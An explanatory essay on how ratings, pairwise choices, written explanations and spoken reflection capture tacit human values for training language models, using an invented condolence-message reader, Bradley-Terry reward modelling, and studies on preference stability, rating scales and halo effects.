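# Ratings versus written explanations as ways to capture tacit human values

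## Tacit values and four ways of asking about them

A tacit value is a standard that guides a person's judgements even though they cannot state it fully or correctly. An editor, for example, can see at once which of two paragraphs is better but struggle to say why. Such standards matter to developers of language models, who shape the models partly through people's judgements of their output. A developer who wants a model to write decently to bereaved people can ask people for scores, choices between two drafts, written reasons or spoken reflection. These methods may produce different answers, and some answers may describe a standard the person doesn't actually use.

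### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962). His usual example is a cyclist, who can keep upright without being able to say how, and even with a wrong idea of how it works. *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing* (Polanyi, 1964) gives the correct rule, that the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Telling a beginner this doesn't help. Recognizing a face is similar. Any description of a friend fits millions of strangers, yet we pick the friend out at a glance.

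Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal awareness, which is of the thing a person attends to, from subsidiary awareness, which is of the things they rely on to attend to it. Someone who recognises a face attends to the whole face and relies on the eyes, lips and chin, knowing those features only through what they add to the whole. If the person attends to the features themselves, the features stop contributing to the whole. Similarly, a batsman who watches his bat misses the ball, and a word repeated twenty times loses its meaning. Asking people for their reasons also shifts their attention from the whole to its parts, but experiments have to establish whether this makes their judgement worse.

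Tacit knowledge can sometimes become explicit. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill. He also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. Polanyi liked this design because the experimenter can see that the subject knows something the subject cannot report. A researcher who collects someone's judgements and looks for a pattern in them is in the same position as the experimenter.

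In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi counts implied values as tacit knowledge, along with tradition, inherited practices and prejudgements. But the comparison with skills is weaker for values, because there is often no outside event to show when intuition has failed, and Polanyi warned that it can fail. A cyclist who makes a mistake falls off, and someone who expects a shock after a particular syllable finds out whether it comes, but someone who ranks letters of condolence badly gets no such feedback.

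### A reader of condolence messages

An invented case makes the problem easier to handle. A reader judges condolence messages drafted by a language model. Only two features count, warmth and restraint, and each runs from 0 to 10. Unknown to the reader, restraint matters four times as much as warmth:

hidden value = 0.2 × warmth + 0.8 × restraint

| Message | Warmth | Restraint | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
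| A | 8 | 3 | 4.0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.8 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 6.4 |

Message A is affectionate but says too much. B is a little cool but gives the family space. C is as warm as A and as restrained as B, so it scores highest. The reader sees only the messages, not these numbers. A real standard would have many more features, and their effects would not simply add together. With an invented reader, though, we know the right answer and can check how much of it each way of asking recovers.

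### Missing words, wrong words and no settled standard

"They can't say what they value" covers three quite different situations.

The reader may have a steady standard but no words for it. Asked why B is better than A, the reader says that it just reads better. The judgements are still sound evidence, and the lack of an explanation does little harm. Someone else can work out from enough judgements how the reader weighs different qualities, or suggest the word "restraint" and see whether the reader recognises it.

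The reader may instead have a steady standard but describe it wrongly, like Polanyi's cyclist with a mistaken theory of balance. Asked what makes a good condolence message, the reader sincerely says "warmth", though restraint matters more to their judgement. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own judgement a confabulation, and have run experiments on introspection to find out how often people give one. In the invented case, a developer who believed the reader would swap the weights, giving warmth 0.8 and restraint 0.2. The developer would then value A at 7.0 and B at 5.2, which puts them in the wrong order.

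Or people may have no settled standard until somebody asks them. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of research on choice, the decision psychologist Slovic thought the evidence best fitted the view that people often construct a preference while answering. He compared this to a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

Much of that evidence comes from gambles. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered players two bets. The first gave eleven chances in twelve of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24. The second gave two chances in twelve of winning 79 chips and ten of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced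 the second higher. The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit the finding. They used better incentives and listed thirteen possible flaws to rule out, but got the same result. The leading explanation is that people focus on the sums of money when naming a price and give more weight to the odds when choosing.

Later experimenters eliminated the effect in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Someone who judges condolence messages for a day's pay usually has none of those aids.

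Baruch Fischhoff, with Slovic and Lichtenstein, argued in *Knowing What You Want* (1988) that when people do not know what they want, the questions used to measure their values can do much to shape the answers. The questions can confuse people, hint at a correct reply, or suggest that an opinion ought to be clearer and stronger than it is. In their book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available.

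All of this is compatible with people having values before they are asked. According to Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, people derive specific preferences from more basic values. A reader may be quite sure that one should not intrude on grief, yet have no view on how much warmth to give up for one more point of restraint until they have to choose between two drafts. *Values and Preferences: Defining Preference Construction* also separates two meanings of "constructed", that a preference changes with context and that a person calculates it while judging. Someone can work out an answer afresh every time and still reach the same one, which would not be a problem for a developer unless the answer changed with how the question was asked.

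A single answer isn't enough to distinguish these situations. A reader who can't explain their preference, one who explains it incorrectly and one who has only just formed it can all pick B.

### Four formats

A *scalar rating* is a number on a fixed scale given to one item. The reader scores each message on its own. If the scores followed the hidden values and the scale allowed only whole numbers, A would get 4 and both B and C would get 6, so rounding would hide the reader's slight preference for C over B.

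In a *pairwise choice*, the reader sees two messages together and says which is better. This requires no scale, and most people find it easy. But each answer records only the order of the two messages, not how much better one is or in what way. Slovic compares choice to a pan balance and rating to a sliding scale. The two instruments put objects in the same order by weight, but choice and rating often produce different orders of preference.

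A *written explanation* is free text in which the reader gives reasons for a judgement or criticises a message. The reader might write that A tells the family how they ought to feel. Such a remark can name a feature that nobody had thought to measure, which no number of ratings would do directly, but it may also name the wrong feature. A general rule stated by the reader, such as "do not tell mourners what they are feeling", is a written criterion, and a set of criteria makes a rubric. Polanyi, discussing how people teach skills, pointed out that a definition ultimately relies on pointing at instances, and that the learner has to make the last step unaided. Similarly, a model given the word "restraint" still has to learn what this reader would count as restrained.

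*Spoken reflection* means talking aloud about a judgement, alone or with an interviewer. It preserves the hesitation and changes of mind that people tend to remove when they write. When the interviewer, now often a language model, helps the person work out what they value, the conversation becomes a guided dialogue. An interviewer can draw out a half-formed standard, but can just as easily introduce one the person didn't have. Slovic reports a proposal by Gregory, Lichtenstein and himself that people who survey the public about environmental values should accept this influence and see themselves as architects building a defensible value rather than archaeologists uncovering one. He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who says that doctors who help patients decide also help form their preferences, and should do so knowingly and without dominating.

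### How feedback trains a model

Most of these responses reach a language model indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model first learns to predict text. It then produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores any response, so that the responses people preferred tend to score higher. The usual formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues describe this standard sequence in *SEAL*. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on a set of preferences without a separate reward model.

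The last step, training the language model, magnifies the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model had learned the swapped weights from the reader who praised warmth. It would give C a score of 7.6, but it would give 8.4 to a gushing message with warmth 10 and restraint 2, which scores only 3.6 by the reader's own standard. Training would then push the language model towards writing messages like that one.

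RLHF is designed to learn a person's preferences, and researchers often call the result alignment with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined how carefully the field uses the word "values". It reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and only 9% based them on principles. These figures are rough because annotators often disagreed. On whether a paper defined value, they agreed 75.1% of the time, and their agreement beyond chance was low (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect). The review also drew its sample from papers citing four well-known works on human feedback and assistant training, which partly explains the leaning towards preferences but explains the missing definitions less well. *Decoding Alignment*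 (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, calls "value" a weasel word, often used to present narrow service goals as universal human values.

The substitution causes a practical problem for tacit values, because a choice that expresses a lifelong standard and a choice the reader made up on the spot become identical entries in the training data.

### Four tests of whether a value has come through

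*Repeatability* means that the person gives the same answer when asked again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends testing for it in two ways. Repeating an item in a later session detects non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no preference and respond only because the task requires it. Rewording the item without changing its meaning detects constructed preferences. The paper advises developers to drop non-attitudes or give them less weight.

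*Prediction of held-out judgements* means keeping some of the reader's judgements out of the training data and checking whether the learned standard predicts them. The choice of held-out cases matters. The swapped weights get two of the three possible pairs among A, B and C right, because C is at least as good as A and B on both features, so only the pair of A and B exposes the error.

*Transfer* is prediction for a new kind of case. For example, a standard learned from messages to widows might be tested on messages to parents who have lost a child, or on a letter to a colleague who has lost a job.

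*Endorsement* is a person's agreement that a description of their values is right. The person reads a statement such as "you care more about restraint than about warmth" and accepts, amends or rejects it.

### Why the tests can conflict

A format can produce repeatable answers that predict poorly. The reader who says "warmth", for example, may say it every week for a year. High repeatability within one format may even come from the format rather than the person. If choosing always draws attention to the odds and pricing always draws it to the money, each method can give steady answers that contradict the other's. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced 90% of such reversals to this kind of conflict between methods and 10% to circular preferences.

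A reward model that predicts judgements well on one kind of case may still fail on another. If the restrained messages in a batch are all short, the model can learn to score short messages highly and predict new judgements from that batch very well. It will then fail on a long, restrained letter. Failure on a new kind of case is hard to interpret, though, because the reader may want something different there. For example, a reader who values restraint at a funeral might find it cold at a retirement party.

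The hardest conflict is between prediction and endorsement. The reader may object when told that restraint counts for four times as much as warmth in their judgements. If they have only been using the wrong words, the prediction deserves more trust than the objection. But the judgements might also show that the reader marks down messages with slightly foreign phrasing, and the reader could be ashamed of that finding even if it is accurate and predicts well. A developer who trained a model on it would capture how the reader judges but not what the reader values. Endorsement isn't a reliable test either, because almost anyone would agree with a description like "you value sincerity", which predicts nothing.

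Reflection can also change the standard being tested. After a long conversation, the reader might decide that warmth and restraint should count equally. A and B would then tie at 5.5, and the new standard would no longer fit the reader's earlier choice of B. This might be a failure of repeatability, if the interviewer led the reader to the new standard, or the reader might have learned something. If a person had no settled standard beforehand, the conversation had no existing standard to distort, and held-out judgements are not a fixed target for prediction. Slovic held that when the right choice is not apparent, truth lies more in the process than in the outcome. On that view, the developer has to examine how the reader came to endorse a standard, as well as whether the reader did.

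## Pairwise choices and the reasons they leave open

Pairwise choices suit people who can't state the value that guides them. Someone who has no word for restraint can still pick B over A because B is restrained. Annotators also don't have to agree on what 6 out of 10 means. Choices are convenient for developers too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction, attributes the popularity of pairwise comparisons to their simplicity and to how easily they fit statistical models of choice. Finding out whether they give better data than ratings would require experiments that collect both.

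A pairwise choice doesn't include the reason for it. How much of that reason a developer can infer depends on which pairs the reader saw and how consistently the reader chose between them.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every item a hidden value and treats each choice as a noisy comparison of two values. The chance of choosing B over A depends only on the difference between them:

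chance of choosing B over A = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of B − value of A))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Two items of equal value each win half the time. An advantage of one point raises the chance of winning to 73%, and an advantage of two points raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to every item would leave these predictions unchanged, and a reader has to pick one letter even if both are dreadful. Choices can therefore show how far apart two letters are, but not whether either is any good.

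The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how developers fit a reward model to such choices. They add a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, the score of a response to a given prompt. For each recorded choice, they put the chosen response's score minus the other's through the logistic function, which gives the probability the model assigned to that choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model starts by scoring A and B equally, the loss is 0.69 whichever one the reader picks. If it scores B at 5.8 and A at 4.0, the loss is 0.15 when the reader picks B and 1.95 when the reader picks A. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. The training data include the texts and the readers' choices, but not reasons such as warmth or restraint.

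### Pairs that separate the features

For the reader of condolence messages, the hidden values determine how often each message wins:

| Choice | Extra warmth | Extra restraint | Difference in value | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −3 | +3 | 1.8 | 86% |
| C over A | 0 | +3 | 2.4 | 92% |
| C over B | +3 | 0 | 0.6 | 65% |

Suppose a developer sees the reader pick B over A once, and knows that the two weights add up to one. B has three more points of restraint and three fewer of warmth, so it has the higher value whenever restraint has the larger weight. A restraint weight of 0.51 fits the choice, and so does 0.99. Repeating the pair narrows this down. If the reader picks B 86% of the time, the implied difference in value is 1.8, which means that a point of restraint is worth 0.6 more than a point of warmth. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would produce that rate, but so would 0.6 and 0,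 and the developer can rule out the second pair only by already knowing that the weights add up to one.

The other two pairs separate the features. C and A are equally warm, so of the two features only restraint can explain a preference between them. The reader picks C about 92% of the time, which is odds of 11 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, reverses the logistic function and gives the difference in value, 2.4. C and A differ by three points of restraint, so each point is worth 0.8. C and B are equally restrained but differ by three points of warmth. The reader picks C about 65% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.6 and each point of warmth is worth 0.2. The developer can therefore work out both weights from the reader's choices, even though the reader may never have used the words "restraint" or "warmth".

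This works only because the reader's choices are inconsistent. If the reader picked C every time, the developer would learn that both qualities count but not how much. The model estimates the size of a preference from how often the reader goes against it. A less consistent reader with the same priorities might produce log-odds of 1.2 and 0.3, and so weights of 0.4 and 0.1. The ratio would still be four to one, but the weights would be half the size.

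The method also needs many answers. Even after 100 choices between C and B, the 95% confidence interval for the warmth weight would run from about 0.06 to 0.34, and nobody can judge the same two letters afresh 100 times. Developers usually pool choices across many pairs and many people instead, and the resulting weights may not match any one person's.

### Weights for a kidney exchange

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used pairs that separate the features this way, for a decision with far higher stakes. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them trade donors, and an algorithm selects the trades. The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient should count. They took the three most common answers and gave each two levels. Patients were 30 or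 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28, including pairs that differed in only one attribute, as C and A do.

The Bradley-Terry scores were 1.00 for the young, healthy patient who rarely drank, 0.24 for the same patient with skin cancer, and 0.003 for the old, heavy-drinking patient with skin cancer, who came last. A patient's chance of being chosen over another is their own score divided by the sum of the two scores, so the top patient would be chosen over the second about 81% of the time. Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it four times as important to save the top patient. The scores reflect how reliably people choose one patient over another, and people can choose almost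 unanimously even when they see only a small difference in importance.

Nobody in the survey had compared saving one patient with saving two, so the researchers used the weights only to break ties between sets of trades that gave the maximum number of transplants. In simulations of five years of matching, the weighted algorithm found a kidney for the top-ranked patients nearly twice as often as for the bottom-ranked. Most of the effect was on patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types. When the researchers kept the weights in the same order but made them almost equal, from 1 down to 0.993, the matches hardly changed.

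So only the order of the scores mattered for breaking ties. RLHF also depends on their size, because training usually balances a higher score against a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different language models, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

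The kidney survey also shows that choices can leave out something people may care about. Only nine of the first 100 people said criminal record ought to count, though Freedman and colleagues thought more might have agreed if asked directly. Because it didn't make the top three, it never varied between the patients, and no number of choices could have revealed how much people cared about it.

### Too many differences at once

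Two real letters differ in far more than warmth and restraint. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, and don't consider that the reason might be Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. But the standard Bradley-Terry model treats every difference in its description of the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

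In experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a language model describes each option as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the option's value is a weighted sum of those numbers. A few dozen choices from one person can't determine 4,096 weights, because infinitely many sets of weights fit those choices equally well. One remedy is to describe the options by a few named dimensions that people can check.

Collecting more choices doesn't always help. Suppose message A is 200 words long and B and C are 100 each. A preference for short messages would then explain the choice of C over A as well as a preference for restraint would. To tell the two apart, the developer needs a fourth message, D, which is as warm and restrained as C but 200 words long. Our reader would pick C over D half the time, whereas a reader who wanted brevity would pick C much more often. Without a message like D, a million more choices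 of the same kind would not distinguish the two readers. Lamparth and colleagues make this point more generally: choices can fail to determine the reward, however large the sample.

### When the reward model scores length

For chatbot answers, the bias is usually the opposite, towards long ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often score long responses highly regardless of how helpful they are, and can favour exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

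Length can matter, though, because a longer answer often contains more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separates length from correctness by using school mathematics, where a correct answer can be short or long. It tests whether wordiness alone makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer. A letter of condolence has no correct answer, so a developer would have to ask the reader whether a longer version was as good as the original.

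Correcting the bias toward length can make a model worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a reward model and subtracted points for length. They compared no penalty with two sizes of penalty, running each version four times. The larger penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the average confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have thought the correction had worked.

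The suggested explanation for the change in confidence and accuracy is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. Without the penalty, both stayed where they were before training, so the penalty is the likely cause. The experiment used only one small model and one reward model. But when Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on removing such biases, none reported enough to rule out a similar shift. They also proved that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't rule it out, however good the test set. Ruling it out requires looking at what the language model writes after training, and measuring more than the feature the developer set out to correct.

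### Preference, habit and fatigue

Even a perfect set of pairwise choices wouldn't fully capture people's values, because people don't always choose what they value. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has been keeping only a few small bags of Doritos in the house to limit how many they eat. Because the Doritos always disappear, the pantry orders larger bags. It predicts the owner's behaviour very well, but the owner ends up eating more Doritos than they want to.

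An inversion problem is the task of working back from behaviour to the state of mind that produced it. Kleinberg et al. compare it to sonar, which can turn the return times of echoes into distances only because physicists know how sound travels through water. Developers likewise need a theory of how people choose before they can infer preferences from choices. More data will improve predictions of what people do, but can't by itself show what they wanted.

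Bradley-Terry is a minimal theory of this sort. It allows for random error but not systematic error. If the reader gets tired after fifty letters and starts to pick whichever is shorter, the reward model will learn a preference for short letters. Kleinberg et al. cite evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and they knew of no algorithm for automating medical judgements that took this into account.

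Expert judgement can also have a consistent bias. Slovic's baseball umpire has a rule book that defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone that umpires actually call is an irregular oval, shorter and wider than the official one. An algorithm trained on their calls would learn the oval. Nobody would have noticed the difference without the rule book, so a similar bias in judging condolence letters, which have no rule book, would go unnoticed.

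An audit of Facebook that Kleinberg et al. describe gives better evidence that this matters. The algorithm that ranks posts in users' feeds placed posts by friends of another race lower, even after accounting for users' interest in the content. But when researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, they valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, a choice people make more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that the feed algorithm had learned a habit its users didn't endorse.

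Slow choices may not always be the ones to trust. Kleinberg et al. define a preference as what someone would choose with more deliberation, and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. This definition is risky for tacit values, since deliberation may draw attention to whatever is easiest to put into words. Kleinberg et al. also accept that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had a lot of practice in a fairly predictable setting. A chaplain who has read thousands of letters to the bereaved, for example, might well judge best at a glance. A developer could ask readers to judge a sample of pairs a second time, slowly, and look for a pattern in the disagreements. That would show where speed makes a difference, though not which answer to believe.

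### The same choice on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make the same choices repeatedly. Participants saw two fictional patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, three meant to be easy and three controversial. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They ran the study twice and, after excluding people who gave fewer than half of the answers, analysed 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second.

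In one controversial pair from the second study, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work. Participants split almost evenly, with 53% of the choices going to A.

A person's stability on a pair is the share of times they chose the patient they picked more often, so it can't fall below 50%. Average stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs in both studies. It was between 85.8% and 87.9% on the three controversial pairs in the second study, and 89.7% on the only pair in the first study that really divided people. So people went against their usual choice 10 to 14% of the time on these four pairs, though the paper's abstract gives a wider range of around 10 to 18%. People varied widely.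 Some participants in the second study split their choices evenly on a controversial pair, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) found similar instability when 288 people rated the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one life to save five. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of people moved from one side of the scale to the other.

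Judgements of chatbot answers may be even less steady. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They chose an answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better.

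These last figures look worse than the kidney results partly because they measure something else. A person who makes their usual choice 80% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time, since either answer could be the unusual one. Likewise, a repeat rate of 73.9% corresponds to making the usual choice about 85% of the time. In a test on held-out judgements, no reward model could therefore predict such a person's individual choices more than about 85% of the time, even if it had learned their values perfectly.

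### Noise, learning or no settled value

A person can have a stable value and still make unstable choices. The reader of condolence messages has weights that never change, yet would pick B over A only 86% of the time, which is about as stable as the participants were on the controversial kidney pairs. When choosing between C and B, the reader would be only 65% stable.

Some of the evidence from the kidney study fits the idea of noise around close calls. Participants answered less consistently when the two patients' total scores were close, using weights estimated from each participant's own choices. Part of this link may come from the method, because the repeated choices were also used to estimate the weights. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for the pair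 described above. They could also go back and correct each choice, but did so less than 2% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the standard itself. They trained a separate model on each session's choices and compared the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Models of a simulated participant who always followed the same rules agreed 88.6% of the time. The researchers took the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But someone with fixed weights who made some random errors would also fall short of 88.6%, so the gap doesn't distinguish a shifting standard from a fixed one applied with some random error.

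Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a change of mind is nothing to worry about if the person had a reason for it, perhaps after thinking the case over or discussing it with someone. Changes that come from this kind of learning should mostly go in one direction and then last, whereas noise should go back and forth. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) presented six kidney scenarios twice in every session, which can help to separate learning from noise. People have little time to rethink their values within a single session, so a reversal there is more likely to be noise or indecision than learning.

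It's harder to tell noise from the lack of a settled value, because both make people waver on close calls. Someone who has never decided how much warmth to give up for restraint may show the same pattern of choices as someone who has decided but applies the standard imprecisely. Repeating the question can't separate the two, although rewording it might. The person may also be indifferent between the options. Boerstler and colleagues note that an indifferent person can choose differently on different days and still be following a consistent policy.

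Developers therefore have to decide what to do with close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with the unreliable answers by keeping only clear preferences. That removes noise, but close calls are where people show how they trade one value against another. If a developer recorded each of the reader's choices once and kept only the clear ones, C over A and B over A would remain, and both fit a reader who cares nothing for warmth. Asking about the close pairs several times on different days would preserve that information, but it would cost more. Boerstler and colleagues recommend doing so when the questions are difficult and the stakes are high.

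## Scalar ratings and their disagreement with choices

A scalar rating can show whether a message is good enough to send, whereas a choice between A and B shows only which one the reader prefers. If the reader scores A at 4 and B at 6 out of 10, a developer who wants only messages above 5 can drop A without comparing it with anything. Ratings also give some idea of how strong a preference is. A two-point gap between A and B suggests a stronger preference than a tie between B and C, and the developer can see this without presenting the same pair many times. Ratings also require fewer judgments, since a hundred messages need only a hundred ratings but form 4,950 possible pairs.

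A reward model can learn from ratings directly. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) rescaled 1–7 scores to run from 0 to 1, then trained the reward model to minimize the squared difference between its output and each score. This method fits each response's score separately, so if one person's 6 means the same as another person's 5, the model will still learn to score those responses differently.

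### Personal scales

Suppose two readers share the same hidden values but use the scale differently. The first reports the hidden value, rounded to a whole number. The second avoids extreme scores and reports 4 plus a quarter of the hidden value, also rounded:

| Message | Hidden value | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5.8 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 6.4 | 6 | 6 |

Rounding to whole numbers changes the second reader's scores for A, B and C from 5.0, 5.45 and 5.6 to 5, 5 and 6. The clear preference for B over A disappears, but the slight preference for C over B remains because the rounding cutoff, 5.5, lies between their scores.

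Pooling scores from the two readers can even reverse the order. The second reader would give a 5 to a message with a hidden value of 3.0. If only the first reader had scored A, giving it a 4, the worse message would rank above A, although the two readers agree about every message.

Developers can rescale each person's scores to the same average and spread. This corrects the second reader's narrow range, but it can't recover the preference for B over A, because both scores are 5. It also assumes that everyone rated equally good letters. If one reader happened to get the worst letters, rescaling would raise their low scores and remove the absolute level, which was the main reason for collecting ratings.

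Another remedy is to show everyone what each score means. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with experts on Chinese painting, who could look at reference paintings for each score throughout the task. Each expert's average score still fell anywhere from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another 81%. The experts didn't all judge the same paintings, which may explain part of the range, but each set contained a similar mix of good, medium and poor work.

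### The number of steps

A finer rating scale loses less information to rounding. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a finer scale also helps training. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts. People rated each response on toxicity and four other qualities, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers then made two coarser versions of the toxicity ratings, one with three steps and one with only "agree" and "disagree", and trained seven language models on each version.

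The models' average toxicity score fell by 0.242 with five steps, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so five steps gave about 22% more reduction than two. But all the raters used the five-step scale, so the result shows what a developer loses by merging answers after collecting them. People might answer differently if they had fewer options. The two-step version also left out neutral answers, which may account for part of its shortfall. Another language model scored the toxicity, and a lower score isn't the same as a closer match to what the raters valued.

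How the researchers combined different people's ratings mattered more than the number of steps. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, 0.158 when they took the majority answer, and 0.039 when they used only unanimous ratings. Using only unanimous ratings also left much less data, since people disagreed about 85% of the time.

Some of this disagreement was between social groups. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Scores alone can't show whether the men found the responses less toxic or used lower numbers for the same reaction. Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same average would erase the gap in either case, and so might hide a real difference in values.

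### One impression behind several scores

A developer who wants to know why the reader prefers B could ask for separate scores for warmth and restraint. However, the reader's general impression of a message can influence every score they give it, which psychologists call the halo effect.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found evidence of this when they asked crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in responses from language models of the time. As an attention check, they sometimes swapped in a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. The swapped responses were irrelevant, but they should have been no more likely to contain false statements, and the instructions told people to judge facts regardless of the request. People still marked them as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, though they didn't rate them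 worse for repetition or formatting.

A confident tone had a similar influence. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. A separate group gave each response a single score for overall quality, which fell most when a model refused to answer and much less when it got facts wrong.

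In the condolence example, suppose the reader moves each separate score halfway towards the message's overall value. A's warmth falls from 8 to 6, and B's rises from 5 to 5.4. A's lead in warmth shrinks from 3 points to 0.6, so the developer can hardly see that the reader gave up warmth for restraint. Asking which message is warmer might not solve the problem, because a reader who prefers B overall may tend to pick B whatever the question.

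### Why ratings and choices can reverse

Rounding and personal scales can hide one reader's preference, but they can't reverse it if the reader uses the scale consistently. Reversals like those of the casino players, who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, need another explanation.

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed that the weight people give an attribute depends on the task. In one task they studied, matching, people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good. For example, our reader might have to say how restrained a message with warmth 5 must be to equal A. By the hidden weights, the answer is 3.75. People are more likely to favour the option that is better on the most important attribute when they choose than when they match, a pattern known as the prominence effect.

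Ratings fall between choice and matching in how much weight they give the most important attribute. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, asked people about pairs of options that differed in two attributes, such as price and quality. The most important attribute had the most influence when people chose an option or said how strongly they preferred it, and the least when they matched options (adjusted one until it was as attractive as the other) or gave their value in money. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) hypothesizes that this happens because people give the most important attribute more weight when trying to tell options apart than when trying to make them equal.

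A shift in weights can reverse a preference. Message E has warmth 8 and restraint 5. If the reader gives restraint a weight of 0.8 when choosing, B is worth 5.8 and E 5.6. If that weight falls to 0.6 when the reader gives scores, B is worth 5.6 and E 6.2. On a scale fine enough to show the difference, the reader would score E higher but still tend to choose B.

It's less clear how the prominence effect applies to tacit values, because experiments like these label the attributes on which the options differ, and a letter doesn't come with labels for warmth and restraint. If our reader believes that warmth matters most but is actually guided by restraint, choosing might make them rely more on warmth, the reason they can state, or more on restraint.

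The psychologist Christopher Hsee gave a different explanation in 1996, based on whether people see options together or separately. Some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with. A may just seem affectionate when read alone, and the reader notices how much it presumes about the family's feelings only when B is beside it. Restraint would then count for more when the two are read together, so A could score well alone but lose to B in a direct comparison.

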